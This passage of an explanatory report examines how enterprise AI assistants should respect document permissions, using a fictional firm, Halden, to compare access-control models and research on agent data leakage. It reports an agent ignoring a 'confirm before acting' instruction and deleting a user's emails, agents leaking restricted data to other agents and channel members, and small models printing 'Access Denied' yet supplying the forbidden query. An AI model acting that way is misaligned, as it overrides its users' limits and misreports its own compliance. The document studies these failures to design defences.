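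The standard was one person's labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The inconsistency doesn't depend on that standard, though, and Thornton and colleagues explain it convincingly. A document's contents often don't show who should read it. The manager of the 2019 project could judge the analyst's request because he knew her job, her reason and the history of the people in his notes.

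### The need to share

A strict need-to-know rule also does harm, which is easy to overlook because people don't see the information they didn't receive. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report gives several examples. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none asked. In other cases, agencies shared information only through a restricted channel, or someone asked for it but the rules prohibited sharing it.

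The Commission objected that need-to-know works only if someone can predict who will need a piece of information. It also thought agencies had the wrong incentives, because they could punish employees for sharing too much but never punished them for sharing too little. It wanted a "need-to-share" culture instead. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law then created a director of national intelligence and required action to improve the sharing of information about terrorism. Executive Order 13526 now requires agencies to prevent unnecessary access, but also to make classified information "accessible to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions.

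Halden bought its assistant for much the same reason. Suppose the 2019 folder contains a surveyor's warning that the smaller factory's roof will need replacing by 2027, at a cost of £400,000. The analyst has never heard of the warning, so she wouldn't ask anyone for it, and the project's manager doesn't know she is preparing a budget. Copilot could find it in response to an ordinary question. If Halden limited the assistant to files she could already show she needed, her budget might be £400,000 short.

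The comparison with intelligence agencies has limits. The Commission was concerned with vetted officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements, and with failures that could kill thousands of people. Some of Halden's 900 employees would enjoy reading about a colleague's illness, and when Halden fails to connect pieces of information, it usually loses money.

The Commission still wanted to limit what each official could read. It proposed that agencies separate the information in a report from the sources and methods behind it, and share the report in its "most shareable, but still meaningful, form". Anyone who needed more could request it and would receive it if the network's rules allowed, with each request leaving an audit trail. At Halden, Copilot could show the analyst that a new roof was priced during the 2019 project and refer her to the project's former manager for details. He would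 then hear her reason and send her the surveyor's warning without his notes on sick staff. This wouldn't work for the factory sale, because even learning that a file exists could reveal the secret.

### Measuring the balance

To settle the argument, Halden has to count both kinds of error, as Thornton and colleagues did with wrongful releases and wrongful refusals. Counting only embarrassing disclosures would always make broad search look bad, and asking staff whether they like the assistant wouldn't settle it either, because they would probably say yes.

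An organization could take 200 of its AI assistant's answers from last month and list every file behind them that came from outside the user's department. The user would judge whether each file improved the answer, and the file's owner would judge whether the user should have seen it. The owners have already read their files, so the review wouldn't expose the files to anyone new, but users would need to know that owners might see their questions. Two people should each judge the same sample of files, because reasonable reviewers disagree about what is appropriate.

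Suppose the 200 answers drew on 90 such files. If 40 files improved an answer and three contained something the user shouldn't have seen, Halden would have a good case for keeping broad search, unless one of the three did serious harm. If only five helped and 20 contained something the user shouldn't have seen, it would have a good case for narrowing the search. The results would probably differ between collections. Old engineering projects might produce many useful discoveries and few complaints, while HR files might produce few discoveries and many complaints. Halden could set a different limit for each.

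The review wouldn't show how much any existing limits hinder staff, because a file that Copilot couldn't search wouldn't be among the sources for an answer. To estimate this, Halden could have someone with wider access run the same 200 questions and note which answers improved. It could also track how often staff ask a colleague for a file, how long they wait, and how many give up.

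## What each permission should mean for an assistant

Suppose Halden runs that review and decides to narrow Copilot's use of HR files. It would then have to write down the new limits, and its existing terms are poorly suited to this because "view-only" and "confidential" don't specify whether an assistant may restate a file, compare it with another or keep what it read. Three proposals have serious supporters: keeping the old meanings and repairing the organisation's permissions, adding separate rights for what software does, or judging each movement of information by its purpose and recipient.

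### Three positions

The case for keeping the old meanings is mostly practical. Halden's administrators understand access lists, its software enforces them, and an auditor can check them. Halden has left its 2019 folder open for seven years and would probably neglect a second set of rules too. Repaired permissions also keep out unauthorized people who don't use an assistant.

Official advice tends to support this approach. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies recommend managing the risks of AI agents within an organisation's "existing security model" and not giving agents broad access to sensitive data.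 ASD ACSC's notice about the guidance (2026) also calls for strictly controlling privileges and limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

Following this advice would fix the 2019 folder. It wouldn't fix the board paper, because the analyst's permission to read that is correct.

The argument for separate machine rights is that the owner of a file like the board paper may want to give a person and a program different access. Microsoft's EXTRACT right partly allows this, but it also controls copying by people. Wei would go much further and define an agent's authority as the set of effects it may produce for one task, including what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, and how much it spends. Ordinary permissions lose this detail. If the company secretary allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, the email system may check only whether the agent may send email. Wei's proposed formal model is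 meant to keep the original restriction in force at every step. It has not been tested in a working organisation, and none of the 55 recent systems Wei compared with it covers all of its parts.

A machine right is still attached to a file, though, and the same sentence from that file may suit one reader and harm another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that access control should govern the flow of information, based on relationships and norms as well as identity. Their system would redact, summarise or paraphrase an answer, whereas older systems only allow or refuse access. The analyst could then learn the likely cost of a settlement without reading about the complaint.

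This is closest to what a sensible colleague would do, and to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, but it is the hardest to get right. The models in the *CI-Work* tests often misjudged what a recipient should see. Few companies seem ready for it. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 63% of organisations can't enforce limits on what agents use data for, although Kiteworks sells data-control products and has an interest in that finding.

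### Seven acts

Halden can take different positions for different files. It can decide more easily if it divides "access" into the separate acts an assistant performs.

Suppose the analyst's budget question leads Copilot to the table of removal costs in the 2019 folder. Copilot has to *find* the table and *open* it. A model then *processes* the text, even if no person reads it. It *derives* new text from the table, such as a sentence on what it costs to empty a building, and it may *combine* the table with other sources, such as the lease on the smaller factory. The system *passes on* the result to the analyst, who may pass it to others. Finally, her chat history, a log or the assistant's memory *retains* the information.

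Some controls already separate these acts. Restricted Content Discovery makes a file harder to find but still lets people open it, and a DLP rule can stop Copilot from processing a file that staff may still open. HR's pay assistant has to process every salary but should derive only averages. An access control list covers opening, but in practice Halden has treated permission to open a file as permission for the other six acts. Researchers proposed rules for most of those six acts decades ago.

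### Passing on and deriving

American intelligence agencies mark some documents ORCON, for "originator controlled". A recipient may read one but needs the originator's approval to share it. In *Originator Control in Usage Control*, Park and Sandhu (2002) explain that the rule also covers any new document that includes the original, and that only the originator can relax the rule. Under ordinary access control, whoever writes the new document can often decide who sees it.

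Suppose the analyst has Copilot draft a budget note that includes the asking price from the board paper, and she wants to send it to the factory manager. The note is hers, but under originator control the company secretary has to approve its release. He could delegate that decision by giving the finance director the kind of licence Park and Sandhu describe, which lets its holder approve further readers.

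Originator control suits quotation better than paraphrase. A note that states the asking price clearly includes part of the board paper. If Copilot advises against long contracts at the smaller factory, its advice may depend on the paper without quoting it. A strict rule would treat the advice as derived text and bring back label creep, while a loose rule would reveal the secret.

Older forms of originator control also work only within one organisation's systems. To extend that control further, Park and Sandhu rely on tamper-resistant software on the recipient's computer, but they concede that such software is hard to make trustworthy on a hostile computer.

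### Processing and retaining

Most systems check a permission only when someone opens a file. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed checking during use as well. The model has three kinds of requirement. *Authorisations* depend on facts about the user and the file, *obligations* are things the user must do, and *conditions* concern circumstances such as the time or the device. Using a file can also change the facts that later checks depend on. For example, permission to print twice runs out after the second copy.

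HR could apply this to the investigation report by letting Copilot process it for the analyst if she is assigned to the factory's budget (an authorisation), has agreed not to share the answers (an obligation) and is using a company laptop (a condition). Each question counts towards a limit of 20. If HR ends her assignment while an agent is halfway through its work on the budget, the next check stops the agent. The check can't undo what the agent has already done because, as Wei points out, withdrawing permission to read doesn't recall information already released.

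An even older rule deals more directly with machine processing. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a requirement, from Clark and Wilson's work on commercial security, that a system grant access to particular combinations of user, program and file. The company secretary could then let the analyst open the board paper in Word but not use Copilot on it. Supporters of separate machine rights want almost exactly this.

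Park and Sandhu also cover part of retention, because they treat the records that a use creates, such as the log a program makes when someone plays a song, as objects with their own permissions. At Halden, a stored answer about the bullying complaint may be as sensitive as the report, and even a log entry shows that the analyst asked about it. *Purpose IR* (2026) distinguishes the evidence an agent needs to compute a result from the information it may keep afterwards. An agent might need the whole report to estimate a settlement, but have permission to keep only the estimate.

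Casbin's *Usage Control (UCON)* describes an open-source extension that implements usage control by monitoring conditions and obligations throughout a session. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader check during use, which assesses how much freedom to act the current evidence still justifies. Under this check, an agent that had begun opening unrelated files could lose the freedom to choose its own sources but keep permission to finish the budget from the files it already had.

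### Finding

Purpose-based access control can keep a record out of search results, so someone with the wrong purpose may never learn that it exists. The idea goes back to "Hippocratic databases". *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) explains that these databases tag data with allowed purposes when it is collected and filter queries against those tags.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above more specific ones. Each item of data has allowed purposes and prohibited purposes. Let A↓ be the allowed purposes plus everything below them in the tree, and let P↕ be the prohibited purposes plus everything above and below them. A request for purpose *a* succeeds only if

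a ∈ A↓ and a ∉ P↕

Suppose Halden's tree has "financial planning" above two narrower purposes, "settlement costs" and "redundancy planning". HR allows its sick-leave records to be used for financial planning but prohibits their use for redundancy planning. A request to use the records for settlement costs succeeds, but a request to use them for financial planning in general fails because it could include redundancy planning. The analyst therefore has to name a specific purpose, much as a careful colleague would have asked her to.

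In Byun and colleagues' system, users state their purpose and the software checks whether their role permits it. People would soon tire of stating a purpose for every question to an assistant. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) instead turns each request into a short-lived certificate that narrows what the agent may do with tools it already has permission to use. The certificate supports a decision about one action but is not "proof that every downstream use of returned data satisfies a privacy purpose".

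### Combining

Financial firms have long needed to limit which combinations of files one person can read, because an analyst who advises one oil company shouldn't see its rival's secrets. Brewer and Nash put rival companies into a "conflict of interest class" and let each person read the confidential files of only one company in the class, so what a person may read depends on what they have already read. A new analyst can choose either oil company, but after he reads Oil Company A's files, the system blocks him from reading Oil Company B's. He can still read a bank's files.

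Suppose two rival steelmakers have each given Halden their confidential costs. A buyer who opens one steelmaker's file can no longer open the other's. He can't get around the rule by using a different program, because Brewer and Nash treat anything a program reads for him as something he has read himself.

That makes sense for a program that opens the file its user chose, but it causes trouble with an assistant. If Copilot reads 30 files to answer one question about freight, it might read the first steelmaker's costs without using them. The buyer would then be barred from the second steelmaker's file because of costs he never saw. Halden could count only what appears in the answers, but then a file could influence an answer without being counted.

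Brewer and Nash also restrict writing, so a person can't copy one company's secrets into a file that a colleague working for its rival may read. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) objected that the original rule let a person write to only one object, and only early on. An assistant writes after reading from many places, so it could hardly answer anything under that rule.

Halden might still use the idea to protect the factory sale. It could put the surveyor's visit, the hiring freeze and the email about the forklifts into one class, so that nobody could get more than one of them through Copilot. The history would have to cover all of a buyer's questions, or he could collect the clues in three separate chats. The rule would also block the factory manager, who needs all three for his job. It works only if somebody has already noticed that the three belong together. Brewer and Nash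 leave inference aside and assume that a firm can disguise a company's data well enough for wider use.

### Minimum-Necessary Communication

In August 2026, Xu, Fan and colleagues, in *MNC* (2026), combined several of these ideas in a system called Minimum-Necessary Communication. It attaches a contract to each piece of information that one agent releases to another agent, a tool, a log or a memory. They write the contract as

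c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

Here p is the purpose, r the recipient, F the set of fields the release may contain, ℓ its lifetime, φ the places it may go next and μ whether anything may store it in memory. Anything derived from the release may have a narrower contract but never a broader one, so F′ ⊆ F, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ and μ′ ≤ μ.

In Xu and colleagues' example, one agent has information about why a person is unavailable, and a second agent has to arrange a meeting. The application prepares several possible messages, such as the full explanation, a redacted summary or a single free time. A checker removes any that break the contract or don't contain enough to arrange the meeting, and the system sends the least revealing message that remains. The second agent receives a time, can use it for one turn, and may not forward or store it. A separate program, the reference monitor, enforces these limits,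 so they don't depend on the second agent following an instruction.

HR could release the settlement estimate in the same way. The contract would specify the factory budget as the purpose, the analyst's agent as the recipient and an amount in pounds as the only field. It would expire when the directors approved the budget. The agent could put the figure in the analyst's draft but not send it to the factory manager.

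Xu and colleagues tested the system on 200 invented scenarios in which agents had to coordinate while keeping some facts private. They ran each scenario with three small models. Five automated attackers then tried to work out the private facts, with and without the agents' internal messages. The last column shows how much those messages improved the most successful attacker's accuracy.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
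|---|---|---|
| Sharing everything | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| Rewriting messages, with no limits on later use | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| MNC, judging each release separately | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| MNC with a running total of past disclosures | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| MNC with a running total and a trusted broker | 37.8% | 1.7 |

The broker does the private calculation itself and returns only the permitted result. Both additions improved privacy, but agents completed fewer tasks. A version that only limited agents to short, fixed messages leaked no more than basic MNC. Much of the protection therefore comes from agents saying less.

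The contract matters more after the release. In another test, every method sent identical text and differed only in how it handled the text afterwards. With rewriting alone, 99.9% of forbidden later uses went ahead, including forwarding, storage and retrieval after the expiry date. With MNC, only 0.4% did, and 99.6% of permitted deliveries still arrived. An ordinary reference monitor allowed 0.8% of forbidden uses, so most of the reduction comes from having any monitor. In the main test, however, the attacker still gained 24.6 points with the ordinary monitor in place.

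Some work can't be done with a short message. On 400 tasks that needed evidence drawn from private facts, agents that shared everything completed 86.5% but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. Basic MNC reduced exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4%. Adding the running total and the broker raised completion to 80.4% and lowered exposure to 1.6%, but the system sent 41.6% of cases to the broker. At Halden, the broker would be someone in HR, or software that HR trusts with everything.

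The models were small and the scenarios invented, so the exact rates may not carry over to Copilot. A more lasting limit of the design is that "minimum necessary" means the least revealing of the messages a developer prepared. A developer can prepare messages for meeting times or settlement estimates, but not for every question an analyst might ask. Xu and colleagues also assume that whoever issues the contracts is trustworthy and that every message passes through the monitor. The contract can't prevent the analyst from telling the factory manager the figure in person.

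### The old permissions rewritten

The table below is an illustration made for Halden and doesn't come from any standard or product. It gives an explicit answer for each of the seven acts. An asterisk marks a default, used where the old permission doesn't cover the act. By default, an approved assistant may find, process, restate and combine files for anyone who may open them. The result may go only to people who can open every source, and the assistant may keep it only while the user still has access.

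| Act | View-only board paper | Redacted investigation report | Summary-only pay survey | Need-to-know notes on sick staff | File labelled "Confidential" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Named readers* | Named readers* | HR only | Others learn only whom to ask | Anyone who may open it* |
| Open | Named readers | Named readers, redacted copy only | HR only | People the owner approves, for one task | People on the access list |
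| Process by machine | Only while a reader has it open | Yes* | HR's assistant only | Only for the approved task | Yes* |
| Derive new text | Yes, beside the paper, with copying blocked | Cost and timetable only | HR approves each new figure | Only facts the owner approves | Yes, with the same label* |
| Combine | No | Not with rotas, calendars, emails or staff lists | Not with other pay figures | Only with files for the same task | Yes* |
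| Pass on | Company secretary approves | HR approves | Approved averages, to budget holders | Owner approves | To people who can open every source* |
| Retain | Nothing after the reader closes it | Until the directors approve the budget | Approved averages, until the next survey | Until the task ends | While the user has access* |

Under the answers in the board paper's column, Copilot could explain the pension figures to the analyst, but she couldn't take the explanation elsewhere. EXTRACT can't allow the explanation without also letting her take it elsewhere. If the paper quoted the bidder's offer, the company secretary would have to answer "no" to machine processing, and the answers in the rows below would no longer matter.

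For the investigation report, the rule on combining sources probably protects the complainant better than the redactions do. The analyst could still compare the report with a rota by hand, but Copilot wouldn't do it for her by accident. However, HR has to list the sources that could identify someone, and it may miss one.

"Confidential" has the most asterisks because the word alone explains so little. Halden has been relying on its staff to share an understanding of the label. An assistant needs that understanding written down as rules. Whether a model would follow those rules is a separate question from what they should be.

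### Standards and official guidance

Halden can't copy these answers from an official source, because no standard or government guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to define machine processing of a document as a right separate from reading it.

NIST has come closest to asking for a separate machine right. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. One aim is for access systems to tell an agent from a human. Any separate machine right needs this, because a system that receives only the analyst's name can't apply a different rule to her assistant. The draft also raises, but doesn't answer, the questions of how to rate the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether the user may see the combined response. It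 excludes systems that only retrieve documents and write from them, which is how Copilot handles an ordinary question.

The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November conference session. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage that month. NIST had also begun a series of blog posts on the subject, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. For now, separate machine rights exist mainly as features of particular products, such as EXTRACT and Google's rule for Gemini, so a company that changes supplier may have to define them again.

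### Objections

The person who shared a spreadsheet with the whole company because he was in a hurry will not set seven rights on it. Even if each right could only be granted or denied, there would be 128 combinations. Park and Sandhu call their design "a fairly complex model" and left its administration for later work.

Halden could instead offer the table's columns as five ready-made choices and connect them to its sensitivity labels. The company secretary would then only have to pick "board paper." This would work well for new files of a familiar type, but it does nothing for old ones. Nobody will classify the 2019 folder, so the default will let Copilot search it. As people who prefer to repair permissions would point out, only restricting access to the folder would help.

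As with view-only files, strict rules can drive people to AI apps their employer hasn't approved, and the temptation would grow if Halden followed the agencies' advice literally and kept agents to low-risk tasks. The default in the table therefore gives assistants wide latitude to process information but strictly limits what they can pass on. An analyst who gets a useful answer from Copilot has less reason to try an unapproved app, and even a partial answer is better than a refusal. HR could give her the settlement estimate the day she asks.

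The reply is weaker for the few files with strict rules, which are often the ones people most want help with. Halden could count blocked requests and ask the users what they did next. Some wouldn't answer honestly, so Halden would learn where the rules cause trouble but not how often people evade them.

People can also misstate their purpose. The analyst could ask about the complaint "for the budget" when she is just curious. Byun and colleagues' check would reject that reason from a buyer, whose role doesn't include the factory's budget, but would accept it from her. Deriving the purpose from her request doesn't help much either, because she chooses the words. A stated purpose leaves a record that HR can compare with the budget she produces, which may deter her. The record can't prove what she was thinking, but neither could the colleague who used to ask her why she wanted a file. It is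 safer to limit what even an honest purpose obtains, for example by returning only one figure for "budget", so that she gains very little by lying.

None of the proposals convincingly handles collections, which have no single owner. The surveyor's visit belongs to the facilities team, the hiring notice to HR, and the forklift email to whoever wrote it. Under originator control, all of them would have to approve an answer that used all three, and an answer drawn from 12 files might need 12 approvals. Each owner could reasonably approve, because each would see only one harmless item. Someone must specify the secret before a running total of disclosures, like the one Xu and colleagues tested, can measure how much of it has been revealed.

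Halden could make someone responsible for the secret itself. The company secretary would keep a list of files that point to the factory sale and stop Copilot from combining them. This might work for a sale that the directors have already discussed, as long as he finds the right files. It can't protect a conclusion that nobody has drawn yet, for example that a pattern of sick leave points to a dangerous machine. The list would also be a risk, because the administrator who entered it into the software could work out from it that Halden was selling the factory.

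## Where the rules are enforced

Halden could apply its new rules at two points. Software can withhold a document before the model reads anything, as Copilot's permission filter already does, or the model can read the document and, as instructed or trained, leave parts of it out of the answer. The filter looks up a name on a list and gives the same result each time. The model has to interpret the rule, the question and the text, and its interpretation may vary from one time to the next.

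In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft argue that only a fixed filter can reliably keep confidential information from people who aren't entitled to it. They also think the filter has to check more people than the one who asked.

### Checking every recipient

Bhatt and colleagues propose that an assistant use a source only if every recipient, meaning anyone who will see the output, is allowed to open it. Suppose Halden's analyst asks Copilot to draft an email telling a buyer why his spending limit is lower next year. She is allowed to open the investigation report, so the filter lets it through, and the draft could mention an expected settlement. Under the proposed rule, the system would also check the buyer's permissions and leave the report out because he isn't allowed to open it. It would do the same check for anyone copied on the email, or for everyone who can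 read a shared document.

The rule has an exception for drafts that a person reviews before sending. The system may ask her for consent to use the source. An assistant that sends messages on its own has to leave the source out. This exception is the weakest part of the proposal. Bhatt and colleagues reason that a user should control her own sensitive information, but the report belongs to HR, which gave it to the analyst for one purpose. Under originator control, the system would have to ask HR for consent instead.

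The strict version also has a drawback. A steel supplier can't open any of Halden's files, so an assistant drafting a reply to him could use only the messages he has already seen, public information and whatever the analyst typed. The reply might contain so little that the analyst pastes in the figures herself.

Bhatt and colleagues reject the usual alternatives because they work only some of the time. A DLP rule can recognise a bank account number, for example, but it can't detect whether an ordinary sentence came from a file the recipient isn't allowed to open. They also show that an outsider can obtain confidential information by exploiting an assistant that doesn't check recipients.

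### Models trained on company documents

Companies can also fine-tune a model, training it further on their own documents so that it learns their terms and templates. The trained model contains no separate access list for each document, so a filter has none to check when someone asks a question. The model may quote or paraphrase the documents in its answers. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a person use such a model only if that person has permission to open every document in its training data.

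One objection to differential privacy is that a company's secrets are often spread across many related records, and protecting them all together would make the model perform too poorly to be useful.

Under their rule, an administrator who knows which staff the model is for can simply pick every document that all of them may open. Without a fixed list of users, the administrator has to choose the people and the documents together. Suppose Halden has three candidates and four documents:

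| | Budget handbook | Cost forecast | Board paper | Directors' contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company secretary | May open | May open | May open | May open |
| Analyst | May open | May open | May open | No |
| Factory manager | May open | No | No | No |

Bhatt and colleagues treat such a table as a graph that links each person to the documents they may open. They look for a *biclique*, a group of people and a group of documents in which every person may open every document. Any biclique is safe under their rule.

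Halden has three sensible choices. It could train a model on only the handbook and serve all three people, which makes three lines. It could train on three documents and serve the company secretary and the analyst, which makes six, or train on all four and serve only the company secretary, which makes four. The second choice is best by number of lines, but it leaves the factory manager without a model and the directors' contracts out of the training data. Serving more people generally means training on fewer documents.

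No known method is always fast at finding the biclique with the most lines in a large company, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their program collects every document that everyone on the list may open, then multiplies the number of people by the number of documents. It keeps the highest product for which both groups meet a minimum size.

The shortcut finds the right answer in Halden's table but can miss it elsewhere. Suppose the company secretary, the analyst and the factory manager may open one document, and the company secretary, the analyst and the HR director may open another. The best choice is the company secretary and the analyst, who can open both documents, giving four lines. Neither access list consists of just those two people, so the program would choose a group with only three lines. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to matter little in companies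 where a few lists govern a great many documents. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, its product for training models on a customer's data.

Counting lines also treats an old canteen menu as equal to a cost forecast, so Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights. They don't solve the harder problem of keeping the model safe when access lists change. If the company secretary took the analyst off the board paper's list, the analyst would have to lose access to the model too, or Halden would have to train another without the paper. The method also depends on the lists being right. Everyone at Halden can open the 2019 project folder, so its notes on sick staff would qualify as training data for a model serving all 900 employees.

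### Answers in shared channels

In group chats, checking only the permissions of the person who asks isn't enough, because other people can see the answer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) explains that only channel members with a Copilot licence can ask Channel Agent questions in Microsoft Teams, but any member can see the reply. The agent can also join meetings and group chats. According to Microsoft's *How to get answers to questions using Channel Agent*, participants who aren't members of the channel can't ask the agent questions but can see its answers.

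The agent takes files only from its own channel's folder, so most members can usually open its sources. But it can reveal the contents of files in that folder that have narrower permissions. If HR stored the investigation report in a budget channel with 12 members and let only the analyst open it, the agent could summarise it for her in front of the other 11, because it checks only her permissions. Microsoft's security guidance still described this limitation in April 2026.

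According to Microsoft's setup guide, the agent has a safeguard: if other members lack access to a file, or the agent can't check whether they have it, it asks the user whether to share the response. This resembles the consent exception that Bhatt and colleagues allow, and has the same weakness. Microsoft is stricter about outsiders, since the agent doesn't work at all in a channel with external users. The agent was still in preview in August 2026, so these details may change.

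The two Microsoft documents conflict on DLP rules. The setup guide says the agent won't use files that a DLP rule withholds from AI, but the security guidance says customers can't use DLP to stop the agent summarising labelled files. A company that relies on such rules should test them. The guidance also warns that the agent may cross information barriers, which are settings that keep groups such as two rival deal teams apart. The agent's answers show a sensitivity label but don't carry the label's restrictions, so people can copy the answers and other channels' agents can use them.

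Meeting summaries can also expose information from restricted transcripts. After a meeting it has joined, the agent summarizes the transcript, and users have 24 hours to reject the summary. If nobody responds, the agent keeps the summary and can use it to answer questions from channel members who missed the meeting and can't open the transcript. A filter that checked whether each recipient could open the transcript would have prevented this.

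Other workplace agents have similar problems. Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams* explains that SharePoint agents shared in Teams also answer according to the permissions of the person asking. Beede, in *Confused Deputies in Slack*, describes a month of security testing on two agents that companies had connected to Slack, a workplace chat service. In threads with several users, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. The agents also sometimes acted with the broad permissions of a service account, which belongs to a program, so they weren't limited to what the asker could do.

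### Agents that send messages to other agents

When several agents share a task, the recipients include other agents. HR might let one agent use the investigation report to estimate a settlement, and that agent might pass the complainant's details to another that needs only the figure. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, October 2026) studied this with 485 invented scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. It varied the number and arrangement of agents in each scenario but kept the rules on who could receive what unchanged.

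Adding agents mainly changed who received protected information. In runs with no attacker, the information reached a newly added agent in 35.3% of scenarios when one coordinator directed six workers, and in 49.9% of scenarios in a seven-agent hierarchy with two layers of managers. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, even when the researchers added attackers.

Leak rates varied widely by model. In the larger arrangements, GPT-5-mini leaked to added agents in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, while Gemini-3.7-Flash did so in 9.3% to 11.5%. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal history in 63.6%. HR's reports consist largely of that kind of narrative. The software connecting the agents had an even larger effect than the model. With the same model and tasks, unauthorised leakage ranged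 from 0.29% in one framework to 43.38% in another.

Ogundoyin and Ikram then built a filter that looks for protected information in each message, checks whether this recipient may have it, and disguises or removes it only if not. They compared it with a filter that redacts everything it detects:

| Filter | Protected information still disclosed | Permitted disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | Not applicable |
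| Redacting everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Checking the recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient preserved far more legitimate communication and leaked only slightly more. In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, the software had failed to recognise the protected information. Bhatt and colleagues avoid this problem by withholding the whole document, which removes the need to judge which sentences are sensitive. Their method also withholds every harmless sentence, so HR's agent couldn't pass on the settlement figure unless HR had put it in a separate file.

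### Asking the model to refuse

A model can in principle be selective, telling an analyst what a complaint cost but not who made it. The simplest method is to write the rule into the model's instructions, but instructions can fail badly. The accountancy body ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to "confirm before acting" in February 2026, then had to switch off her computer to stop it deleting her emails.

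*Role-Conditioned Refusals* measured how well models apply access rules to databases. Each model received a question, a user's role and a list of the tables and columns the role could read. It had to write a query if the role allowed one, and refuse otherwise. The researchers used two sets of databases, Spider and the more complex BIRD.

The model can err by allowing a forbidden request or by refusing a legitimate one. The study reports wrongful refusals as a share of all refusals, so it doesn't directly show how many legitimate requests the model refused.

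| Method | Forbidden requests allowed (Spider) | Refusals that were wrong (Spider) | Forbidden requests allowed (BIRD) | Refusals that were wrong (BIRD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, deciding in one step | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a separate check of the query | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B, after training on Spider | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

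A separate check clearly helped. Training worked well on the kind of database used in training, but much less well on the other kind. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway.

The models made more errors when the access policy was longer. On BIRD, 13.7% of refusals by the method with a separate check were wrong under short policies, compared with 46.6% under long ones. The paper also reports that the share of forbidden requests this method allowed rose from 5.5% to 33.0% under long policies. This contradicts the same results, which show that it refused 97.4% of forbidden requests under those policies. The 5.5% and 33.0% figures look like rates of wrongful refusal placed under the wrong heading.

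These models are old and small, and current ones would probably do better. But an ordinary program produced the correct answers by comparing each query with the permitted tables and columns. When such a program can apply a rule, there is little reason to use a model instead.

### Controlling what happens inside the model

Two papers from overlapping teams describe attempts to make refusals more dependable by changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text while the model processes it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, January 2026) found that the same question produces measurably different activations under different departments' permissions.

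One method stores an average set of activations for each department. When a user asks a question, software measures how far the model's activations are from the average for that user's department. The model answers normally if they are close and refuses if they are very far. If the distance is in between, the software shifts the activations towards the average for the user's department and away from the averages for the others.

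Zhang and colleagues tested three models on invented questions about five departments, including HR and finance. Their violation rate, based on how often answers contained another department's restricted terms, was 0.5% to 0.9% with the method and 1.8% to 3.3% with written instructions alone. This measure could miss paraphrases. They give no rate of wrongful refusals, but they set the threshold so that about one legitimate question in 20 would fall outside the safe range. For one model, the share of answers that met the user's legitimate need fell from 81.2% with written instructions to 75.2% with the method. They tested only single questions and warn that the method may work less well where departments' permissions overlap or an answer combines their information.

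*Permit*, published in May 2026, also adjusts activations, but trains a small set of adjustments for each permission. Its test used medical-system records, four job roles and four levels of access. The model always had the restricted text in its input.

| Model and method | Answers that leaked restricted information | Permitted facts included |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rule | 96.8% | 80.7% |
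| Llama 3.1 8B, written rule | 9.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *Permit* | 0.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no rule | 97.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written rule | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, *Permit* | 2.5% | 78.2% |

There is no separate count of wrongful refusals, but the last column suggests that *Permit* didn't reduce leaks by withholding permitted facts. The results are impressive for such small models, but if Halden's staff asked 1,000 questions a day that gave the model restricted text, a leakage rate of 2.5% would mean 25 leaks a day. The test also looked for particular facts, so it could miss secrets that a model reveals through text that looks harmless. *Permit* offers no formal guarantee and presents its method as an addition to ordinary access control.

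### When an agent summarises its own history

Limits on an agent can also change during a long task. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software running the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. The analyst might tell an agent to prepare the budget and send it only to the finance director. If the summary includes just "prepare the budget and send it", the agent no longer has the instruction limiting who can receive the budget.

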